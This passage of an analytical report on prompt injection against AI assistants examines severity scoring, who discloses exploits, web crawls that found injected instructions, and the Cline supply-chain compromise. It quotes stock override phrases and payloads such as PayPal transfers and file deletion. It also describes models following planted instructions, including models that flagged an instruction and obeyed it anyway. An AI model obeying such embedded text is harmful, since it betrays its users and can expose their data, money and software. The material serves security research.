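- Content-related issue: the attacker only influences what the model writes. Microsoft assesses these cases separately, under its responsible AI principles.
- Not in scope: the attacker extracts the system prompt, whatever it contains.

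Microsoft says it also considers ease of exploitation, but the table has no row for it. The guide also doesn't specify whether a routine question counts as interaction, so whoever scores a flaw must make the same choice that moved the invented flaw from High to Medium.

The guide and CVSS can rank the same two flaws differently. The security company STAR Labs lists both ratings for three Microsoft flaws, two of them in its *CVE-2026-26136* (2026) and *M365 Copilot* (2026).

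| Flaw | User interaction | CVSS score | Microsoft's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-53773 (GitHub Copilot) | Required | 7.8 | Important |
| CVE-2026-26136 (Microsoft Copilot) | None | 7.5 | Critical |
| A March 2026 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Required | 7.1 | Important |

The GitHub Copilot flaw has the highest CVSS score because an attacker could run any command on the machine, but Microsoft rated it below CVE-2026-26136, which only leaks information. The ratings of all three flaws fit the guide's distinction between attacks with and without user interaction. Sorting repairs by CVSS score therefore gives a different order from sorting them by Microsoft's ratings.

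Google rated Rehberger's 2023 Vertex AI finding separately for impact and likelihood, which lets an assessor record that a serious attack rarely works. The bounty platform Intigriti says CVSS suits an injection that makes a customer-service chatbot return another customer's order details, but not harmful or biased output. *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System*, an OWASP project, argues that CVSS is insufficient for AI systems in general, partly because retraining or new prompts can silently change how a model behaves. Such changes are a problem for any fixed score, including one from a new formula.

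### Outcomes that leave little trace

Many reports never get a public score. A vendor may call the behaviour expected, as Slack did when it replied that all members could search public channels by design. It may also place the attack outside its threat model, as Anthropic did with code that runs after a user trusts a project. Duplicate reports don't get separate records either. At least three people found the Copilot flaw CVE-2025-53773, but it has one record, so the database doesn't show how easy the flaw was to find.

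Fixes that vendors make silently on their own servers are harder to trace. In 2024, Rehberger and other researchers reported that an injection could steal data from Microsoft Copilot using ASCII smuggling, which hides text in characters that screens don't display. Microsoft patched the flaws without disclosing how, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024). Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a similar attack would still work.

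Adir Gruss of Aim Security told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft first tried to fix EchoLeak in April 2025 and found further security issues around it in May. The public CVE record omits both the failed attempt and the additional issues.

### Two disputed rejections

Tenable found that a file's name could inject instructions into GitHub's Copilot Chat. According to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, the company contacted GitHub on 9 July 2025 and learned that it had to report through HackerOne, which Tenable said it could not use. On 6 August, Tenable noticed that Copilot Chat had become open source and that its security file directed reports to Microsoft, and it submitted the finding there the same day.

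The vendor replied that this was not a security issue because Workspace Trust, the editor's feature for restricting unfamiliar projects, should mitigate it. Tenable published the finding as an advisory anyway. The vendor has a point, because Workspace Trust lets users open a suspicious project safely. But, like Claude Code's trust dialog, it doesn't help when a stranger's pull request reaches a trusted project. By publishing CVE-2025-53773 six days after Tenable's submission, Microsoft had also accepted that injected text in a project can cause a vulnerability.

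The engineer John Russell reported four issues in Microsoft Copilot, including direct and indirect injections that exposed the system prompt. According to the security company TecnetOne, Microsoft dismissed all four because they did not meet its criteria for a vulnerability. Russell argued that they allowed risky behaviour. The blog HackingPassion reports that Anthropic's Claude blocked the same attacks, which suggests that Microsoft could have prevented them.

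For the system prompt leak, Microsoft applied a rule it had already published. A competitor's success in preventing such a leak shows that a defence is possible, but not that the leak harms another user. The rule itself is easier to criticise, because it excludes system prompt extraction even when the prompt contains API keys or internal web addresses, which Gulyamov and colleagues say developers often include. Google's earlier rules did not exclude extraction in those cases.

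### How ratings shape the record

Awards in Microsoft's consumer Copilot bounty program depend on severity. In February 2025, Microsoft added its severity guide for online services to the program, so conventional web flaws in Copilot could qualify under rules written for them. Because user interaction separates an Important rating from a Critical one, researchers have a reason to look for a version of an attack that needs no click, and to call it zero-click when the victim's only action is asking a question.

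The rating also affects whether a flaw gets a CVE number. Under the CVE Program's rules, a vendor has less reason to publish a record for a flaw in a hosted service if it rates the flaw low. Researchers who count CVE records will then find mostly the flaws that vendors considered serious.

High scores also suit headlines and summaries. HackingPassion introduces EchoLeak with Microsoft's 9.3 and does not mention NVD's 7.5. The security company Wiz calls CVE-2025-53773 "critical" in the same paragraph where it reports a score of 7.8, which CVSS labels High. Someone who picks prominent cases from such coverage will repeat its exaggeration.

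### Repair priority and averages

Scores are most useful for deciding what to repair first within one product. If one team scores every flaw and handles routine questions consistently, its ranking can be sound even if another team would score them differently. Microsoft says it always prioritises Important and Critical issues in its online services. A CVSS score does not include the number of customers affected or the money at stake, so the team has to account for those separately.

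Average scores are much less useful. vuln.today gives a mean of 6.7 for 17 vulnerabilities in the prompt injection class CWE-1427. That mean combines CVSS versions 3.1 and 4.0, which treat user interaction differently, and includes the misfiled Johnson Controls installer flaw at 8.6. Removing that flaw lowers the mean only to about 6.6. The problem with averaging is harder to fix, because the scores only roughly rank severity. Specialists sorted real vulnerabilities into severity groups, and FIRST then adjusted the formula to match their judgment, accepting errors of up to 0.5. The increase in severity from 5 to 6 therefore need not equal the increase from 8 to 9.

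Averaging scores by surface can reverse a ranking. Suppose the public record has one email flaw scored 9.3 and one calendar flaw scored 7.5. If a researcher then discloses a second email flaw scored 5.3, the email average falls to 7.3, below the calendar average, although email now has two known flaws, including the highest-scored one.

The scores also depend on aspects of the attack other than the surface. An email that makes an assistant leak a mailbox can score 9.3. If the same email were sent to an assistant that can only write summaries, it would count as a content-related issue under Microsoft's guide and would probably get no score.

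## Who publishes the exploits and why

A vendor can only score a flaw that someone has found and reported. Johann Rehberger found twelve of the 36 cases in Brodt and colleagues' table, so his choice of products and methods affects the ranking of surfaces more than anyone else's. Another thirteen cases come from companies that sell security products.

### Eighteen disclosers

The paper's references name a source for each case. Attributing the cases requires some rules for joint work:

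- A joint paper counts once, for the team that wrote it.
- Papers by largely the same people count as one discloser.
- Work by an employee counts for the company that published it.

| Discloser | Kind | Cases | Which |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehberger | Independent | 12 | Bing Chat, Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT (two), Claude Computer Use (two), DeepSeek, Devin (two), GitHub Copilot, Windsurf, AgentHopper |
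| PromptArmor | Security company | 3 | Slack AI, Claude Cowork, Notion AI |
| Nassi and co-authors | Academic | 3 | Morris II (an email worm), APwT, Invitation Is All You Need |
| Aim Security | Security company | 2 | EchoLeak, CurXecute |
| Noma Security | Security company | 2 | ForcedLeak, GeminiJack |
| Trail of Bits | Consultancy | 2 | Theft of chat history by a tool server, backdoor through GitHub Copilot |
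| Legit Security, Zenity, Lasso Security, Cato Networks, Radware, Varonis | Security companies | 6 | CamoLeak, AgentFlayer, IdentityMesh, HashJack, ZombieAgent, Reprompt (one each, in that order) |
| Greshake and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, Lee and Tiwari | Academic | 3 | Not What You've Signed Up For, ArtPrompt, Prompt Infection (one each, in that order) |
| Willison | Independent | 1 | Hidden text in an image for GPT-4V |
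| The Guardian, the Freysa attacker | Other | 2 | ChatGPT Search, Freysa |

The top discloser has 33% of the cases, the top three have 50% and the top five have 61%. Three companies tie for fourth place with two cases each, so the top-five share is 61% whichever two of them are counted.

Splitting each paper equally among its authors would reduce Nassi's three cases to one, because each paper has three authors. Rehberger would still have twelve, because the references list him as the sole author of each. Someone other than Willison may have found the GPT-4V case, because the reference is to his blog, where he often describes other people's demonstrations.

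### The table's own authors

Nassi also co-authored the table. All three of his studies reach five of the paper's seven attack stages, the most that any case reaches. Six of the other 33 cases also reach five. One of his studies, APwT, is the paper's only example of the reconnaissance stage, in which the injected prompt makes the model describe the application around it, and that description is used to choose the next action.

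Researchers who compile a table of attacks are more likely to remember the cases they worked on. They can also fill in more columns for those cases, because they know exactly what their own attack did at each step, while someone else's blog post may leave steps out. This doesn't mean that the team inflated its own results.

Well-known researchers may benefit in the same way. Rehberger published his first attack on Claude Computer Use in Embrace the Red's *ZombAIs*, within days of the product's release. *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use* (Martin, 2024), published on 24 October for HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security, describes an attack on the same product. The table includes Rehberger's attack but omits HiddenLayer's, as well as HiddenLayer's work on Gemini for Workspace. If it included both, HiddenLayer would have as many cases as Aim, Noma or Trail of Bits.

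### What each group gains

Independent researchers can earn bounties, but Rehberger's attack on Claude Computer Use shows that they also publish when they don't expect one. Anthropic closed his report as "Informative" because its disclaimer already mentioned the risk, according to his conference slides, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (Rehberger, 2025). He published the attack anyway and was still presenting it a year later. Publication also brings speaking invitations and a reputation in the field. O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch September 2025* (2025) called his August series "essential reading" for AI developers and security professionals. He also wants to pressure vendors. On the series website, Embrace the Red's *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025), he promises to draw attention to those that don't respond.

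Academics need publications, and reviewers look for something new, so each academic case tends to introduce a different idea, such as a self-copying email or a forbidden word drawn in keyboard characters. Another web page attack on another assistant would be hard to publish as research, even if it affected more people.

A consultancy such as Trail of Bits earns money from clients who want their systems tested, and publishing a good exploit shows them its skill. Security companies can use an exploit to sell a product, even if someone else found the exploit. Prompt Security's *Claude Computer Use a Ticking Time Bomb* cites Rehberger's attack and ends by promoting the company's own protection for desktop AI tools. The Guardian got a news story, and the Freysa attacker won the money on attempt 482.

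| Group | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 to January 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researchers | 2 | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Security companies | 0 | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Academics | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Consultancy | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 12 | 21 | 36 |

The number of cases rose from 12 in 2024 to 21 in the final period, and security companies account for all of the growth. Cases published by everyone else fell from 11 to 9. Security companies may have entered the field because assistants had become more dangerous, because customers had started to buy protection for assistants, or both. Either way, the rise partly reflects how many companies were looking for exploits.

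### The August 2025 series

Rehberger's Month of AI Bugs shows how one person's plans can look like a trend. Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, 25 of them about coding agents. Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025) announced in advance that the series would mainly cover coding agents, and said that he had spent many weekends and evenings on it. He first had the idea more than two years earlier, when ChatGPT introduced plugins. If he had gone ahead then, the record might have a peak in plugin attacks in 2023.

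Rehberger reported a flaw in the coding agent OpenHands on 13 March, one in Claude Code on 26 May, the GitHub Copilot flaw on 29 June and one in Amazon Q Developer on 5 July, but he published all four in August. He also spoke at several conferences that month, which gave him another reason to publish then. Other researchers have a similar incentive, because the large security conferences Black Hat and DEF CON take place every August.

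The number of posts per product is just as misleading. Windsurf has four posts and GitHub Copilot has one, but the Copilot post describes how an attacker could run any command on a developer's machine. Rehberger decided how to divide his findings, and someone else might have covered all the Windsurf flaws in one post.

He also reused some attacks. Embrace the Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands* describes how he pointed OpenHands at the web page he had used against Claude Computer Use. He changed only the program for the agent to download, and the attack worked. He reused the page "to keep it simple" and noted that he could have put the same text in a GitHub issue. Anyone recording this attack would list it under web pages, although the researcher chose a web page mainly for convenience.

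Conference talks can lead to the same work being recorded more than once. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), a paper about Rehberger's August series, lists six conferences where the research appeared between August and December 2025. Brodt and colleagues date AgentHopper to December and cite a talk, but Rehberger had already published it as the last post of the series.

Rehberger's second Claude Computer Use case, also from December, may be a duplicate. His December slides show the web page that *ZombAIs* (Willison, 2024) had quoted in October 2024. The table's row could instead refer to a second attack, described in heise online's report on the talk, *39C3*, in which a fake "Are you a computer?" dialog got the agent to run a command from the clipboard. But the OpenHands post had already mentioned that technique in August, so December is the date of the talk for either attack, not of first disclosure.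 If the row is a duplicate, Rehberger has eleven of 35 cases, and web pages have seven instead of eight.

Without Rehberger's work, the August peak disappears. With AgentHopper moved to August, that month has nine cases, five of them from his series, and the other four equal the number for January 2026. The move towards coding agents is smaller without his work but still there. Coding agents account for ten of the 21 cases in the final period, counting Devin and AgentHopper as well as the seven that Brodt and colleagues label as coding assistants. Without his cases, they account for five of 15, compared with none before 2025.

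The compilers' choices also affected Rehberger's share of the cases, because the table includes only five of the 29 posts. If each of the other 24 had its own row, Rehberger would have 36 of 60 cases.

### The ranking without Rehberger

Each cell in the table below shows the count of surfaces first with Rehberger's twelve cases and then without them. The table treats mixed cases in the same three ways as the earlier count.

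| Surface | Mixed cases kept apart | First surface named | Every surface named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 8 → 2 | 10 → 3 | 11 → 3 |
| Repository or issue | 5 → 3 | 6 → 3 | 7 → 4 |
| Direct prompt | 4 → 3 | 4 → 3 | 4 → 3 |
| Email | 3 → 2 | 4 → 3 | 6 → 5 |
| Document or skill file | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 5 → 5 |
| Link parameter or fragment | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| Workplace chat | 1 → 1 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
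| Calendar | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 2 |
| Image, form, ticket, tool server (total) | 4 → 4 | 4 → 4 | 4 → 4 |
| Several or unspecified | 6 → 4 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Total | 36 → 24 | 36 → 24 | 43 → 30 |

Web pages lose their lead under all three methods of counting mixed cases. If mixed cases are kept separate, repositories and direct prompts tie for first. If each is counted only under the first surface it names, five surfaces tie at three cases each. If each is counted under every surface it names, email and documents lead with five each. The ranking of individual surfaces changes with the method, and one more published exploit could change any of the three rankings.

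Removing a smaller discloser affects the top of the table less but can leave lower rows empty. Without PromptArmor's disclosures, web pages would still rank first, but there would be no cases that used only a document or only workplace chat.

Rehberger used web pages in at least six of his twelve cases, but the security companies didn't name an ordinary web page as the way in for any of their thirteen. Eight of the thirteen came entirely through inputs that office workers handle, such as emails, documents, enquiry forms and tickets. Timing may explain part of the difference, because all but one of the companies' cases date from June 2025 or later, when assistants could read more kinds of input. But Rehberger was still using web pages then. The companies sell to businesses, so an attack through an enquiry form makes a better sales argument than one through a random website. A lone researcher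 can put up a web page in minutes without a company account.

All twelve kinds of surface still have at least one case when Rehberger's are excluded, so the evidence that attackers can reach a model through each of them doesn't depend on his work. Excluding his cases doesn't make the count a more accurate measure of risk, though, because the flaws he found were real and the attacks would have been possible no matter who found them.

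### Whether the incentives make findings unreliable

Commercial and personal incentives are a poor reason to dismiss a finding. Companies that sell security products often publish enough detail for the affected vendor to reproduce the attack. BugCrowd, for example, reproduced Radware's attack on ChatGPT. Vendors fixed at least nine of the thirteen cases these companies published. A security company that invented a flaw would risk the vendor, which has full access to the system, publicly denying it.

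Rehberger's findings have similar support. Anthropic rated the Claude Code flaw he reported as high severity, gave it a CVE number and reported it fixed eleven days after his report. Amazon fixed the same weakness in Amazon Q Developer and published an advisory, though without a CVE number. heise online reports that Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and others patched flaws he had reported. Others also found the Copilot flaw, so he is unlikely to have been mistaken about it.

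A vendor's fix is much stronger evidence that a flaw is real than that the disclosure emphasized the right things. When Microsoft patched EchoLeak, it confirmed that data could leak, but not that "zero-click" was a fair description or that email deserved more attention than calendars. People who disclose exploits choose the label, the product and the surface, and they have reasons to prefer whatever will impress clients, reviewers or conference audiences.

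They also seldom publish failures. Rehberger's account is more informative than most because it covers every coding agent he reviewed, and he states that all of them had vulnerabilities. But he chose the agents himself and gives no success rate for each surface. His slides do mention that Devin often refused an attack that put all its instructions on one web page, but consistently followed one that split them across two. Brodt and colleagues' table lists the version that worked.

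## Injected instructions found on the public web

Published exploits are biased towards attacks that worked. Searches of live web pages avoid some of this bias, because an instruction planted on a page stays there whether or not it works. In 2026, an academic team and three technology companies published results from such searches. They found thousands of instructions aimed at AI systems, but few resembled the exploits that researchers disclose.

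### The largest search

Khodayari and colleagues searched for injections in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They collected known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", swapped in synonyms to make 3,963 variants, and checked every page for all of them.

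The search produced 27,860 matches, many of them in tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The team grouped similar matches, inspected representative pages and reviewed the unresolved cases one by one. Two reviewers worked on separate parts of the data and cross-checked 200 entries from each part. They confirmed 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about eight pages in every million.

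The paper's larger total, 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages, includes results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. The team searched both only for pages that contained the phrases, so the additional 3,312 instances can't be expressed as a share of all pages searched. In the abstract, the team attributes all 15,387 instances to the 1.2 billion addresses, but dividing the first figure by the second would overstate how common injections are.

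The validation was also less manual than the paper's description suggests. The team automatically accepted every match in an HTTP header, the information a server sends before the page itself, because standard headers would not normally contain such phrases. The rule is sensible, but it covers 7,887 instances, just over half of the total.

### A few phrases copied many times

Many of the instructions differ by only a word or two. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them into 363 templates, and 54 of these account for 95% of all instances. The most common template is a command for the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. It appears 3,504 times on 373 hosts.

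Another template is an instruction to repeat a fixed string forever, and it appears about once on each of 1,018 hosts. Almost the same number of hosts, 1,017, send an instruction in an X-LLM header. These are probably the same servers. If so, a single operator or a shared configuration could be responsible for about half of the 2,042 hosts in the dataset.

Instance counts are even less reliable as a measure of how many people plant injections. A site owner can create hundreds of instances by adding a line to a page design, and four of the ten most common templates each appear on only one host. Khodayari and colleagues recommend counting hosts when the site's operator wrote the instruction, and counting pages when many people post on one platform, as with job advertisements.

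The finding that 99% of the instructions try to override the model's current task is partly circular, because many of the search phrases were commands to ignore earlier instructions. The EchoLeak email never mentioned an AI, so it might not have matched any of the search phrases.

### Who wrote the instructions and why

In Common Crawl, 80.6% of the injected instructions were in content from the site's operator, 17.6% were in material that others had submitted to a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in user comments and posts. With Censys and Shodan included, the shares are 78.4%, 20.1% and 1.4%, which don't total 100% because of rounding.

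Instructions in comments and similar posts were the smallest group in the crawl, with only 220 examples, but they matter most to people who use assistants on sites they trust. Tenable's attack on ChatGPT used a comment under someone else's blog post. Most of the other instructions in the crawl came from people writing on their own websites.

| Purpose | Instances | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
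| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | Return random numbers |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | Do not train on this page |
| Identifying AI bots | 3,096 | Start a job application with a phrase that gives the bot away |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
| Promoting a person, product or source | 1,521 | Write only a positive review |
| Stealing data | 13 | Reveal the system prompt |

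The counts for each purpose add up to 20,249 rather than 15,387 because one instruction can have several purposes. This overlap also makes the purposes hard to interpret. Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but one of their data protection examples is an instruction to return random numbers, followed by terms for anyone who trains a model on the site. Much of the disruption may therefore come from site owners trying to spoil the data that scrapers collect.

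Instructions to steal data are rare. There are 13, of which nine are for the system prompt and four are for secrets such as API keys. At least one is hard to take seriously, because it is to email the model's prompt data with a limerick about cheese. A larger group of 157 instructions contains destructive commands, such as deleting files or database tables.

About 87% of the instructions are invisible to human visitors. Hidden text would be good evidence of bad intent in an email, but it is weaker evidence on the web. Most of the invisible instructions are in headers, comments in the page's code or other places that browsers never display, and a site owner who wants to address only machines would naturally put them there.

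Many of these injections have also been in place for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues found year-old copies of 8,620 of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive, and 65.8% of those copies already contained an injection. A site owner who objects to AI crawlers might leave a page unchanged for a year, but someone running a short criminal campaign probably would not.

### Tests on thirteen models

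To test whether the instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues randomly picked 100 different ones and a page containing each. They gave each page to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 trials. They checked by hand whether each model had followed the injected instruction.

The formats differ in how much of the page's structure the model receives. Plain text contains only the words, HTML adds the page's code, and the raw response adds the server's headers. A snapshot is a structured description of the page as a browser renders it. In some trials the model produced no usable answer, mostly because the page was too long for its context window (the amount of text it can process at once).

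| Format | Model complied | Model failed to answer | Compliance among completed trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

A model can't follow injected instructions on a page it never finishes reading, so counting failed trials makes HTML and raw responses look safer than they are. Leaving those trials out, as in the last column, changes the results little. It also doesn't fully remove the bias, because small models failed most often and were the most likely to comply, so the completed trials contain too few of them.

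Small models complied with 8.0% of the instructions in plain text, the highest rate for any group. If all the failed raw-response trials had finished and the models had complied at that rate in those trials, overall compliance with raw responses would be 0.2% + 25.8% × 8.0%, or about 2.3%. This is a rough upper limit based on a pessimistic assumption. Plain text would still have the highest rate, but by a much smaller margin.

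Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to the loss of the page's code in plain text. Without that code, nothing marks a sentence as coming from a hidden element, so the model treats it as ordinary content. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison has another weakness. Headers appear only in the raw response, so any header instructions among the 100 could not have worked in the other three formats. The 3.9% may therefore understate how often models follow instructions that reach them as plain text.

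Model size also mattered. The three small models, each with at most eight billion parameters, accounted for 50 of the 81 successful injections across all formats. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, together complied in five of 800 trials. In six trials, the model pointed out the malicious instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

These rates apply only to summaries. The trials tested whether a model would follow an instruction such as writing in German, but not whether an agent with tools would send an email or delete a file. The rate for agents could be lower if they have extra safeguards, or higher if they are easier to mislead over a long task.

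### What Google, Palo Alto Networks and Forcepoint found

Google also searched Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots contain two to three billion pages each, for common injection phrases. It then used Gemini to judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, and had people review the results. Khodayari and colleagues warn that language models used as detectors may themselves be vulnerable to injection, although human review would catch some of the resulting errors.

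Most of the injections Google describes are harmless or self-interested. Some site owners told assistants to change their tone as a prank, and others wanted them to recommend a business or add context to a summary. One tried to lure AI crawlers to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several commands to delete a user's files. It concluded that these mostly came from individuals running experiments or playing pranks.

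Google reports that malicious detections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gives no counts. The rise could have been from 2,500 to 3,300 or from 25 to 33, and the smaller one could easily be chance. Snapshots also vary in size, and Google does not say whether it adjusted for this. Two points in time are weak evidence for Google's expectation that attacks will grow in number and sophistication, though it may be right.

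Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, used the company's security telemetry for its report *Fooling AI Agents*, which identifies 22 techniques for building or hiding injections. The most elaborate case is a scam advertisement for military glasses that the team first reported in December 2025. The page contained 24 injection attempts, all intended to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Some were in invisible text, some used lookalike letters from other alphabets, and a script assembled others only after the page had loaded.

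Palo Alto Networks calls this the first real-world "bypass" of AI advertisement review, but says in the same report that it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a deployed ad-checking agent. The scammer tried to get past a reviewer, but it isn't publicly known whether a reviewer ever read the page.

Unit 42's report rates the severity of each injection by what its author wanted, because defenders rarely see which injections succeed. A one-line joke that asks a model to delete a database would therefore be rated critical, above a well-made attempt to get a scam approved, which is rated high.

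Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes ten live pages that the security company Forcepoint found by looking for four phrases in its telemetry. One tells an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, one directs donations to a payment link, and one contains a command to delete files. Sewani calls all the authors attackers, but some of the pages have more innocent explanations:

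- A page that asks for an API key also tells the AI not to reveal "the flag". In security contests, a flag is a secret string that players have to find, so this could be a puzzle.
- A hidden line in a website's footer asks AI summaries to credit the site's author, mention his consulting work and repeat the word "cows".
- A comment that tries to make Anthropic's models refuse to answer has the label "AI funnies". Sewani suggests that the label is a disguise, but it may simply be accurate.

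Sewani also takes repeated wording across websites as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found far more repetition but no evidence of coordination. "Ignore all previous instructions" is a well-known phrase, and people can copy it without working together.

| | Where they looked | How they selected cases | Denominator | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Common Crawl, Censys, Shodan | 3,963 phrases, then rules and manual review | 1.2 billion addresses, for Common Crawl only | None apparent |
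| Google | Common Crawl | Common phrases, then Gemini and human review | Two to three billion pages per snapshot, but no count of injections | Sells AI products and wants customers to trust them |
| Palo Alto Networks | Its own telemetry | Detections on malicious websites | No estimate of prevalence | Sells protection against these attacks |
| Sewani | Forcepoint's telemetry | Four phrases, then ten chosen cases | None given | Sells protection against these attacks |

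The companies' commercial interests are a reason to doubt their emphasis more than their evidence. Sewani published the ten web addresses, so others could look at the pages. But a security company gains more from calling a page "weaponized" than from calling it a joke, and a list of ten striking cases doesn't show how many dull ones the company left out. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google and Forcepoint published in the same week. Readers could take the two reports as independent confirmation of a wave of attacks, although Google thought most of what it found was amateurish.

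### An attempt is not a victim

The page is evidence only that somebody wrote the PayPal instruction. For the instruction to harm someone, an agent with access to a payment account would have to open the page. The software would have to pass the comments in the page's code to the model, though many tools remove them. The model would then have to follow the instruction, and the payment would have to go through without the user or the payment company stopping it.

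Evidence of the later steps would have to come from the agent's logs, the payment records or the person who lost the money, as in attacks with known victims. Finding no victim in a crawl therefore doesn't show that an instruction failed. The PayPal line might have cost someone $5,000 without leaving a trace on the page.

### What public crawls miss

A crawl of the public web doesn't cover email, private documents, calendars or workplace chat, so it can't be used to rank web pages against those surfaces. Google adds that Common Crawl leaves out most social media, because it skips pages that require a login and sites that ask not to be crawled. It probably also misses some of the site owners most hostile to AI scrapers, since they are likely to make the same request.

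An attacker can also deliberately hide an injection from crawlers. Tenable served its injection only to OpenAI's browsing system, so an archive would have stored the harmless version of the page. Keyword searches also miss instructions that are in images or worded unusually, so Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound.

How many injections an assistant encounters on the public web depends on which sites it visits. Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates on the 10,000 most popular sites, and the highest concentration on sites ranked between 100,000 and one million. An assistant that mostly visits well-known sites would encounter fewer injections than the overall rate suggests. One that searches job listings or small shops could encounter more, because those categories had higher rates even among some popular sites.

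### Crude instructions and disclosed exploits

Most of the instructions on live pages are a sentence or two long, and the people who wrote them seem to know nothing about the product that will read them. Aim Labs, by contrast, built EchoLeak around the filters and allowed domains of one product. A web page that tells any model that reads it to reveal its system prompt usually has no exfiltration channel, because the model would show the prompt to its own user and not to whoever wrote the page.

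Google looked for criminal use of the data-theft prompts that researchers published in 2025 and did not find a significant amount. Google suggests that attackers have not yet put this research to use at scale. There are at least two other explanations. Vendors had fixed many of the published flaws, so copying the old prompts onto a website would achieve little. And an attacker with a working exploit for a company's assistant would have more reason to attack that company by email than to post the exploit where any crawler could find it.

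Some more capable attacks have since appeared on the web. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports malicious sites that impersonate legitimate services and contain instructions for AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns from that research, a payment scam disguised as software documentation and a fake cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers first raised their pages' search rankings so that agents were more likely to find them. Zscaler is another security vendor, but these attackers had planned how an agent would reach the page, which most people who wrote the injections in the Common Crawl data apparently had not.

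People who plant injections on websites also have different aims than the researchers who disclose exploits. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, instructions that promote a product, person or source outnumber attempts at data theft by more than a hundred to one. Bounties such as Microsoft's pay much less for manipulating answers than for running code, so researchers have little financial reason to look for the kind of manipulation that website owners most often attempt for their own gain.

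## Confirmed attacks and attacks shown only by researchers

News reports use "in the wild" both for hostile instructions that someone has put on a web page and for prompt injections that an attacker has used to steal something. Very few cases clearly involve theft. The best documented is an attack on the coding tool Cline in early 2026, and even in that case one step is inferred.

### A scale for the evidence

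Five levels separate what people have shown from what they have only attempted or feared.

| Level | What happened | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Working demonstration | A researcher made the attack work on a consenting target | A detailed write-up, ideally with the vendor's confirmation |
| 2. Payload aimed at real users | Someone put an injection where strangers' assistants could read it | The text, its location and some sign that the author wanted a model to act on it |
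| 3. Execution in a real system | A model followed the injection without its owner's consent | The agent's log, or traces that the injected action left behind |
| 4. Confirmed harm | The victim lost money, data or control of a system | An account from the victim or vendor that links the loss to the injection |
| 5. Repeated use by attackers | Attackers succeeded on separate occasions | Several cases that each reach at least level 3 |

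The levels rank attacks by strength of evidence, regardless of severity. A demonstration of an attack that could empty a bank account stays at level 1, while a prank that many people have carried out can reach level 5.

Each incident also needs a note on whether the injection was the entry point, a later step or absent. Malware that runs an AI tool on a computer it already controls doesn't count as prompt injection, because the attacker could run commands there anyway. An agent that exceeds its instructions without an attacker's text steering it doesn't count either.

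### The Cline compromise

In December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up a bot that used Anthropic's Claude to sort new issues on GitHub. Rizwan (2026) reports in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, that anyone with a GitHub account could start the bot by opening an issue, and that Claude could run shell commands while reading it. The bot had few permissions of its own, but it shared a cache (a store of reusable files) with the workflow that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker who controlled the bot could push the genuine files out of the cache and plant altered ones. The nightly workflow would then load the altered files and expose the tokens Cline used to publish its software.

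In *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan says he reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January and tried to reach the company three more times without an answer. He published it on 9 February, and Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes. But when staff replaced the exposed tokens, they deleted the wrong one for npm, the registry for JavaScript packages. On 17 February someone used the token that still worked to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. The altered version also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and stayed up for about eight hours.

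The attacker had found the flaw before Khan published it. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from an archive of GitHub activity. Someone had opened it on 28 January with an injection in the title, closed it about five minutes later and renamed it "user error". The wording closely followed tests that Khan had run in a public copy of the project, so the best-documented real attack reused a researcher's demonstration.

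| Step | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Someone sent the bot an injection | The issue that Bargury recovered |
| Claude followed it | No public log, but Claude complied in all of Khan's tests on the copy |
| The attacker altered the cache | Nightly builds failed from 31 January to 3 February in a way typical of a cache-poisoning tool that Khan had released |
| The attacker stole the npm token | Someone used it for the unauthorised release |
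| Users installed the altered version | Download counts and a rise in OpenClaw installations |

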